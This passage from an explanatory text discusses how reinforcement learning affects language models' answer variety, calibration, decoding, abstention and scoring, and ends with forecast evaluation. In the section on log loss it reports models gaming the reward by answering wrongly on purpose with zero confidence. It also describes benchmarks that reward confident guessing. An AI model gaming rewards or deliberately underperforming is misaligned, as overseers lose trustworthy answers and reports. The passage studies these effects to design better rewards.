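The best direct measurements come from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built five kinds of problem with many valid solutions, and programs that identify which solution a model has found. They measured variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, which does not rise merely because a model is right more often. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each kind of problem with three versions of reinforcement learning, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

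Large commercial models also show little variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 map-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. This doesn't show that rewards were the cause, because nobody outside the company can test the same model before it was trained with rewards.

A loss of variety matters most to users who sample many answers and keep the best one. Researchers measure success in this setting with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 5%. If training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 40%, but pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%.

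Real changes are usually much smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a loss of one problem in thirty, which could easily be chance on a small test. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the average number of different openings Qwen3-4B wrote fell from 15.6 to 3.2. Yet its pass@256 on problems from a US mathematics competition fell only from 63.7% to 63.0%, so most of the lost openings were not needed to solve those problems.

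Counting openings or wordings can also overstate how varied a model's solutions are. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) groups solutions to maths problems by approach. All the trained models used fewer approaches than the starting model, including those trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Those methods rewarded surface differences, which a model can produce without changing its approach.

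Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also teaches models to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that most training updates concern problems the model can already solve. These updates add little to what it can do and keep narrowing its answers, so a fall in pass@k may hide new successes. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that training on hard problems can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, while making it forget easier ones. On unfamiliar tasks, where models forget less, pass@k can rise. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect depends on the starting model: training mainly improves its choices on problems it can already solve, and may produce new abilities on problems slightly too hard for it.

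The narrowing is also partly avoidable. D'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model has found and keep training on all of them equally, which improved accuracy and variety at three model sizes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports a simpler remedy, in which the starting model writes most of the text and the trained model makes the choices at a few points. This kept most of the gain in pass@1 (19.0%, compared with 19.8% for the trained model) and raised pass@256 to 70.0%.

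### What happens to stated confidence

A model can also state how confident it is in its answer. Its confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the reward depends only on the answer, so a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model gives it with certainty or with doubt.

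In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), rewarding only correct answers raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on competition problems. The model's accuracy improved, but its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a different reward, which they call RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score of the confidence:

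z − (c − z)².

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The best confidence for any answer is c = p, which makes the last term zero. A model that reports its confidence honestly in this way has an expected reward of p², which grows with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the example with three answers, the expected reward with c = p is 0.16 for the first, 0.1225 for the second and 0.0625 for the third. Giving the first answer with a confidence of 1 lowers its expected reward to 0.16 − 0.36, or −0.20.

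The best answer under RLCR is always the most likely one, so the new reward corrects the model's confidence without restoring the variety of its answers. It also rewards progress on hard questions less. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925. Under the plain reward, both add 0.05.

### Why log loss fails here

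Log loss is also strictly proper, so it might seem just as suitable. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an honest model's expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.4 this is about −0.27. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 earns 0, because its confidence is perfectly accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that a model does better by being wrong on purpose whenever p is below about 0.648.

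The Brier score can fail in the same way if its weight is too large. With a weight of k, the expected reward for honesty is p − kp(1 − p). For k = 2 this is negative whenever p is below one half. The largest weight that never makes a deliberate error worthwhile is k = 1, which RLCR uses. Log loss works if its weight is small enough. At a weight of about 0.19, a deliberate error increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below roughly 1%.

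Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B. When they rewarded only calibration, by either score, accuracy fell below 0.1%, because the model could earn a perfect score by always giving a wrong answer and saying it was wrong. The table shows the accuracy when they also rewarded correctness, on HotpotQA trivia questions with some of the evidence removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
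|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 63% | 21% |

Accuracy falls proportionally most on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The effect was small on an easier set of maths problems, where subtracting the full log loss lowered accuracy on easy questions only from 95% to 94%, perhaps because the model was usually right and giving up would rarely have improved its score.

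### How well does RLCR work?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so that some questions were much more uncertain than others. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, on subjects such as maths, science and general knowledge.

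| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model was trained on. Damani and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so such a penalty can't explain the result. The table also shows that correctness training doesn't always increase calibration error. On HotpotQA, it lowered the error from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often. But 0.37 is also the share of answers the model got wrong, which is the calibration error of a model that is always certain. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

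Training on maths problems gave similar results. RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness-only reward. On these problems, a separate network trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it requires running two large models. On unfamiliar tests, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.25, about the same as the better of two such networks.

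Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the instructions, which also required the RLCR model to write an analysis of its own uncertainty. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to write one too, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

Later papers confirm the gain in calibration but sometimes find a larger loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on maths with both rewards. On maths tests, RLCR cut the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.32 to 0.16, while accuracy fell from 66.6% to 66.0%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the error fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%. All three models remained overconfident on unfamiliar subjects. Lee and Lee were comparing RLCR with their own method, and may have put less effort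 into tuning RLCR. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average over eight tests, for models with 4 and 30 billion parameters.

RLCR training can also fail to find p, even though p is provably the best report. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward left the average confidence of Qwen3-14B between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. A likely reason for the stuck confidence is that training can learn only from confidence values the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. If a model always reports 0.9, the group contains no answer with a confidence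 of 0.6 that could receive a higher reward. He and colleagues found that their RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, although its instructions allowed any number of decimals.

### Training models to list several answers

RLCR trains a model to give one answer and one probability, which is still far from the distribution the model learned in pretraining. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to list different answers and reward it for each correct one. The expected reward is the sum of the answers' chances of being correct, so the best list contains the most likely answers. For the question with chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the best list of two contains the first two answers and includes the correct one 75% of the time.

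The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write lists of three answers. They used DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions for which several diagnoses can be plausible, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with more than one solution. For comparison, they drew three separate answers from a model trained to give one, and also asked that model to write a list.

| | DDXPlus: correct answers per set | DDXPlus: top answer right | MBPP: correct answers per set | MBPP: top answer right |
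|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single answers | 0.62 | 50% | 0.98 | 29% |
| Same model, asked for a list | 0.67 | 42% | 0.95 | 35% |
| Trained on lists | 0.79 | 42% | 1.35 | 49% |

Training on lists increased the number of correct answers in both cases. On DDXPlus, the top answer (the first in the list) became less accurate. The single-answer model lost just as much accuracy when asked for a list, so the drop may be due more to the list format than to the training. The reward also does not depend on the order of the list, so it does not train the model to put its best answer first. On MBPP, the top answer also became more accurate. Lists used fewer tokens because the model did not have to repeat its reasoning for every answer. A set of three diagnoses took 677 tokens instead of 1,191.

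A second version extends RLCR to lists by having the model give a confidence for each answer and subtracting the average Brier score from the reward. On DDXPlus, the confidence in the top answer was almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0.01. On MBPP, the error was 0.37, which is lower than the 0.53 of single-answer RLCR but still large.

On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, lists made calibration worse. The calibration error for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, as if one of them had to be right. The right answer was in the list less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far below 1. Puri and colleagues had hoped the model would try lower totals during training and learn from the higher reward, but it did not.

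## How should one answer be chosen from a distribution, and when none?

A network trained with log loss learns a whole distribution, so engineers can calculate whichever of the mean, median or mode suits each user's loss without retraining the network. In language models, the step from a distribution to an output is called *decoding*.

Engineers can also train a network directly on the user's loss. This can work better when the network can't represent the true distribution, because training concentrates on the errors that matter to that user. But the engineers have to know the loss in advance, and a user with a different loss may need a different network.

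### Whole sentences and single words

When an output has several parts, the best answer depends on whether the user needs every part to be right or counts the parts that are right. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the two-word output (a, a), and 0.3 each to (b, b) and (b, c).

| Output | Probability | Average number of words right |
|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (b, b) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
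| (b, c) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| (b, a) | 0 | 1.0 |

A user who needs the whole output to be right should get (a, a), the most probable output. For a user who counts correct words, the expected count is the sum of the probabilities of being right at each position, so each word can be chosen separately. The most probable first word is b, at 0.6, and the most probable second word is a, at 0.4, so the best output for this user is (b, a), even though its probability under the model is zero.

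If the three outputs were "New York", "Los Angeles" and "Los Altos", this user would get "Los York". Squared loss had a similar effect when it gave a repair time of 3.45 days. A user who finds "Los York" useless doesn't really judge an output by how many of its words are correct. One simple remedy is to consider only outputs that the model might write, of which the best are (b, b) and (b, c).

Language models write one word at a time. The simplest way to decode, *greedy decoding*, takes the most probable next word at each step. Here it picks b and then b or c, so it misses the most probable output, (a, a). *Beam search* keeps several unfinished outputs at each step. If it keeps two, it will still have both a and b after the first word and will then find (a, a).

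### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The most probable output isn't always desirable. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) examined machine translation with an exact search, which is too slow for everyday use but always finds the most probable translation. Beam search missed that translation for more than half of the sentences. Missing it often helped, because the most probable translation was frequently empty. In an English–German example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the empty translation was the most probable, and the best of the top ten translations ranked tenth.

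An empty translation can be the most probable one even if the model hardly ever produces it. Suppose a model stops before the first word with probability 0.001, and its most probable full translation has 20 words, each with a probability of 0.7 given the words before it. That translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is lower than the empty one's. The other 99.9% of the probability is spread over a huge number of real translations. The model is wrong to give an empty translation a probability as high as 0.001. This error hardly matters if the system samples from the model, but a system that looks for the single most probable translation will return the empty one.

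*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* replaces zero-one loss with a loss that gives credit for similar wordings. ("Risk" is another word for expected loss.) Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Sample many translations from the model. They serve both as candidates and as stand-ins for the unknown correct translation.
2. Compare each candidate with every sample, using a measure of similarity.
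3. Average each candidate's similarities and keep the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, with f for the similarity, h for a candidate and r₁ to rₙ for the samples, the choice is

h* = arg max (1/n) Σ f(h, rⱼ).

If the loss is minus the similarity, this is the expected-loss rule with a sample average in place of the expectation. In the two-word example, ten typical samples would contain (a, a) four times and the other two outputs three times each. (a, a) matches an average of 0.8 words per sample and the others match 0.9, so the procedure chooses (b, b) or (b, c). An empty output matches no words, so it scores zero.

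The method takes a lot of computation. Sakai and colleagues drew 256 translations per sentence, so comparing every candidate with every sample would take 65,536 comparisons. The method also depends heavily on the similarity measure. Some popular measures give a different result when the two texts are swapped, so they tried weighting the two directions differently. The effect of these weights depended mainly on the similarity measure and much less on the task. However, they graded the translations with the same measures they had used to choose them, and a better score doesn't necessarily mean that readers would prefer the translation.

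Ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding can only pick one of the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) instead converts each sampled answer into a simpler object, such as a set or a number, and calculates the best object directly. Suppose the question is which oceans border the United States, and the loss is the number of oceans wrongly included plus the number wrongly left out. The best set contains every ocean that appears in at least half of the samples. If there are three samples, one listing only the Pacific, one only the Atlantic and one only the Indian Ocean, no ocean reaches one half. The best answer is then the empty set, with an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.33 for naming any one of the three.

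The researchers tested this on four open models, with 20 samples per question. On questions with several right answers, Gemma-3-4B made an average of 0.89 errors per question with beam search, 0.84 with the best of the samples and 0.73 with the calculated set. For the larger Qwen3-30B, the figures were 0.58, 0.55 and 0.53. The gains were largest when the samples disagreed. Some improvement was likely, because the test counted the same errors that the method minimises. But the method also raised the AlignScore of Gemma-3-4B's summaries from 0.83 to 0.88, and AlignScore was not used to choose them. On trivia questions with a single answer, where the best choice is the most common answer, the method did no better than beam search.

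### Majority voting

A model can reach the same final answer to a maths problem through many different solutions, so the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the most probable solution has a probability of 0.05 and ends in 12, while 100 other solutions have a probability of 0.006 each and all end in 15. The most probable final answer is then 15, with a total probability of at least 0.60. Similarly, in the earlier example with three hypotheses, the most probable hypothesis did not predict the most probable outcome.

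There are too many possible solutions to add up, but sampling gives an estimate. The model solves the problem, for example, 20 times, and a program ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most common one. Researchers call this majority voting or *self-consistency*. Each answer's share of the votes estimates its probability, so the most common answer estimates the mode, which is the best answer to report under zero-one loss. Tomov and colleagues point out that the share of votes for all other answers also estimates the chance that the chosen answer is wrong, though only according to the model's own distribution.

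Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A single sample is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over five samples 68% of the time, and a majority vote over 25 samples 85% of the time. If the two percentages were reversed, accuracy would fall from 40% with one sample to 32% with five and 15% with 25. Voting also adds little if training has narrowed the model to one answer per question.

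With longer texts, such as essays, nearly every sample is different and gets only one vote, so voting rarely produces a winner. Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids this problem by counting partial agreement between samples. With numerical answers, one can also take the mean or median of the samples. Tomov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lukasik and colleagues in which answers chosen to minimize expected squared or absolute loss beat beam search.

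### Ratings from a model judge

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the grading model writes its rating, it computes a probability for each of the five numbers, and software can often read these probabilities directly. The table shows an example in which the usual method, taking the most probable rating, ranks two responses differently than taking the mean does.

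| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 3 | 3.40 |

A has the higher mode, although half of its probability is on the two lowest ratings. B has the higher mean. If one drew a rating for each response independently, B would get the higher rating 50% of the time and A 32% of the time, and they would tie 18% of the time.

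*TrustJudge* (2025) argues that the mode discards too much, because very different distributions can have the same mode. A judge split 51 to 49 between 4 and 3 has the same mode, 4, as one split 51 to 49 between 4 and 5, but the means are 3.51 and 4.49. The mean also discards information, since a response certain to get a 3 has the same mean as one equally likely to get a 1 or a 5.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of an LLM judge's rating distribution consistently beat the mode, whether the judge rated responses one at a time, in pairs or in longer lists. The advantage shrank when the judge reasoned step by step before giving its rating, because most of the probability was then usually on one number. Leaving out the reasoning spread the probabilities and often improved the results, in one case by 6.5 percentage points for the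 mean. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually beat the single most probable score, though the best range for the scale varied by judge and data set.

The mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the scale's designers may not have intended. If a rating of 4 means "publish" and 3 means "revise", the user should choose between them using the probabilities and the loss from each mistake.

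### When "I don't know" scores better

So far the system has always had to give an answer. Now suppose it can also abstain. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is above t. The best policy is therefore to give the most probable answer if its probability exceeds t, and otherwise to abstain. As with other unequal losses, the threshold depends on the size of the losses. A penalty of 1 makes it 0.5, a penalty of 3 makes it 0.75 and a penalty of 9 makes it 0.9.

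If the penalty is zero, the threshold is also zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Other scales lead to the same decisions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) multiply all the scores by 1 − t, so that the expected score of an answer is p − t. Another scale gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If abstaining scores 0.75, answering makes sense only with a better than 75% chance of being right.

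A less specific answer is sometimes better than either guessing or abstaining. In the repair example, the most probable time is 0 days, with a probability of 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the owner should not name a number of days but can say "at most two days", which has a probability of 0.70. This works only if the grader gives enough credit for the vaguer answer. If every true answer earned full credit, however vague, "some number of days" would always win.

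### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this incentive for some hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Developers choose between models by their scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed marked each answer right or wrong and gave no points for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which an unhelpful "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

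The other half of their explanation is that some facts follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model can learn that the answer should be a date, but not which one. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but not if the tests that developers care about penalise abstaining.

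*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions, wrong on 76.8%, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%. o4-mini is therefore more accurate, but if a correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0, its average score is −0.56 and GPT-5-mini's is −0.05. Both would have scored higher by never answering. When the researchers told both models to always guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its accuracy had been lower because it abstained more often.

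They also tested a simple check on four models that were among the best in early 2026. Each model answers every question twice and gives a final answer only if it judges the two consistent. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention how answers would be scored.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score at penalty 1, no check | Score at penalty 1, with check |
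|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalized. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when there is. With the rule stated, the check helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The comparison at zero differs slightly from the others because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

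Even when told the rule, the models did not follow it well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question in real life.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. One measure of this is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. In the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues, with no scoring rule stated, this share was 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. A low share doesn't mean a model is knowledgeable, since a model that never answered would have a share of zero. A high share isn't always a mistake either, because a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth making if a wrong answer does little harm.

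OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It is less clear how much of the problem better scoring would remove. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not separate them in an experiment. It proposes doing so by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each is different.

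### Do models follow a stated penalty?

A model that follows the threshold rule should answer fewer questions as the stated penalty rises, and should never decline a question at a low threshold but answer it at a higher one. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

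The wording of the instructions affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. For one model, up to 40% of the questions led to combinations of decisions that no fixed confidence level could explain. Readers of a benchmark that reported only abstention rates could have mistaken the effect of the extra line for caution.

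Small models largely ignored the threshold even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right, so poor estimates of their own chances do not fully explain the failure. With an 80% chance, for example, a model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

Larger models do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other large models. The models' confidence in their answers was a much better predictor of abstention than other explanations, such as the topic of the question. When the researchers changed the internal signals in Gemma that go with high or low confidence, the model abstained less if they boosted confidence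 and more if they suppressed it. Changing the threshold in the instructions also changed how often the models abstained. The instructions told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and only then compare it with the threshold, which may be easier than working out the right policy from a scoring rule.

Even so, the models departed from the rule. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so the most probable one always had a probability of at least 25%, and a model that followed the rule would have answered every question.

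Training models to follow stated penalties has had mixed results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a different threshold t in each prompt and a matching penalty for errors. The model learned to abstain more often, but it did so about equally at every threshold, and it abstained too much even when errors carried no penalty.

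It worked better to train the model to state its confidence c and to let a simple program apply the threshold afterwards. For this, Wu and colleagues averaged the reward over all thresholds. They rescaled the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 2t − 1, which leaves the threshold at t. The program gives the answer when t is below c and abstains when t is above c. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every threshold is equally likely, the average reward is

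(2z − 1)c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt = 2zc − c², with t running from c to 1.

This equals z − (c − z)², the reward for correctness and calibration from the previous section, so training a model on that reward trains it for every penalty at once.

Terven and colleagues also had more success when a separate component decided whether to show an answer. They trained a second model to judge whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right, and showed an answer only if the second model's estimate of the probability that it was right exceeded the threshold. On trivia questions like those in the training data, a filter based on the original model's own judgement answered 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. With the second model, 31% of the questions were answered, and 15% of those answers were wrong. On a different set of questions, the second model still did worse than always abstaining.

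### From confidence to belief

Philosophers similarly ask how confident a person must be in a statement to believe it outright. According to the *Lockean thesis*, named after John Locke, belief is warranted when confidence is above some threshold t. Kenny Easwaran, in *Dr. Truthlove* (2016), and Kevin Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019), connect this thesis to expected accuracy. Suppose believing a truth is worth 1, believing a falsehood is worth −t/(1 − t), and suspending judgement is worth 0. By the same derivation as for the exam, someone who wants accurate beliefs should believe exactly those statements whose probability is above t.

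The penalty t has to be at least 1 for this to make sense. If t were 0.4, someone about to toss a fair coin would do best to believe both that it will land heads and that it will not.

The best-known objection is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. A lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so with a threshold of 0.99 a person should believe of each ticket that it will lose. They should also believe that some ticket will win. These beliefs can't all be true, and many philosophers think a rational person should not knowingly hold inconsistent beliefs.

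The inconsistent beliefs still score very well on accuracy. The penalty for a wrong belief at this threshold is 99 points. Whichever ticket wins, 999 of the 1,000 beliefs about single tickets will be right and one will be wrong, for a score of 999 − 99 = 900. The belief that some ticket will win adds another point. Someone who believed only that some ticket will win would be consistent but score 1 point. Suspending judgement about ticket 1,000 would also restore consistency, and would lower the score by just 0.9 points on average. But the remaining beliefs would then imply that ticket 1,000 will win, which has a probability of 0.001.

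Defenders of the threshold therefore accept some inconsistency. They often compare the lottery to the preface of a careful book, whose author believes every statement in the book but also believes that it must contain a mistake. They have to give up the principle that a person who believes several statements should also believe that they are all true. A hundred independent statements with a probability of 0.99 each have only a 37% chance of all being true.

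Another objection is that high probability is not enough for belief, even if the inconsistency is acceptable. Before the draw, many people hesitate to say outright that a particular ticket will lose. Yet they readily believe a newspaper's report of the result, even if misprints are more common than winning tickets. This suggests that belief depends on the kind of evidence as well as its strength. Dorst's version of the thesis can partly accommodate such cases because its threshold can vary with the statement and the context. But the more freely the threshold can vary, the less the thesis constrains what anyone should believe.

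## What should forecasters be asked for, and how should they be scored?

A forecaster who knows the loss function can work out the best forecast, but people who ask for forecasts often choose the measure of error afterwards. Gneiting simulated the problems this can cause, using an imaginary asset whose value each day is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance σ². The variance changes from day to day and averages 1. The mean of the asset's value on a given day is that day's σ², but on most days the value is well below σ², and occasionally it is far above.

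Three forecasters predict the next day's value on 100,000 days. The statistician knows the current σ² and reports it. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. The table shows their average losses. Percentage error divides the size of the error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (1 = 100%) | Relative error |
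|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Forecaster told the loss in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician knows far more than the optimist and the pessimist, but beats both only under squared error. Under absolute error, the best report is the median, 0.455σ², and the statistician reports more than twice that. When σ² is 1, the statistician's expected absolute error is 0.968, slightly higher than the 0.962 from the pessimist's very low report.

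Percentage error becomes enormous when the asset's value is close to zero. On such days it is roughly the forecast divided by the outcome, so it is nearly proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and so is the optimist's average percentage error. Relative error favours high forecasts instead, because it divides the absolute error by the forecast. The optimist's average relative error is 4.35 divided by 5, or 0.87, while the pessimist's is 0.96 divided by 0.05, or about 19.

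The forecaster in the last row has the same information as the statistician but reports a different number for each loss: σ² for squared error, 0.455σ² for absolute error, almost zero for percentage error and 2.366σ² for relative error. This forecaster ties with the statistician under squared error and has the lowest loss in every other column. A forecast of almost zero is wrong by nearly 100% every day, but that is much lower than an average error of 1,400,000%.

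### Announce the loss or name the feature

Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either announce the loss in advance, so that the forecaster can minimise it, or name the feature they want, such as the mean or the 0.9 quantile. If they name a feature, they should score the answers with a loss that is consistent for it. If they do neither, a bad score may only mean that the forecaster guessed the wrong loss.

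Researchers often ignore this. In 2008, the *International Journal of Forecasting* published 32 papers that compared forecasts by their average error. By Gneiting's count, 21 used squared error, 10 absolute error, 8 percentage error and 4 something else, with some papers using more than one measure.

The organisers of the 2018 M4 forecasting competition announced their scoring rule, but it averaged two measures of accuracy that can have different best answers. Competitors forecast 100,000 series of numbers. One measure was absolute error, scaled by the typical error of a simple method on the same series. The other was "symmetric" percentage error, which divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome. Suppose the next value of a series will be 1, 2 or 10, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. The best report under absolute error is the median, 2. Under symmetric percentage error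 it is 1, with an expected loss of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a report of 2. Competitors could submit only one number, so they could not give the best answer under both measures. *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), an invited commentary on the competition, addresses this problem.

### What people report when nobody specifies

Surveys of economic expectations word their questions differently. According to Patton's *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (2019), the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks what respondents "expect" inflation to be, which a statistician might take as a request for the mean. The older Livingston survey asks only for "your forecast".

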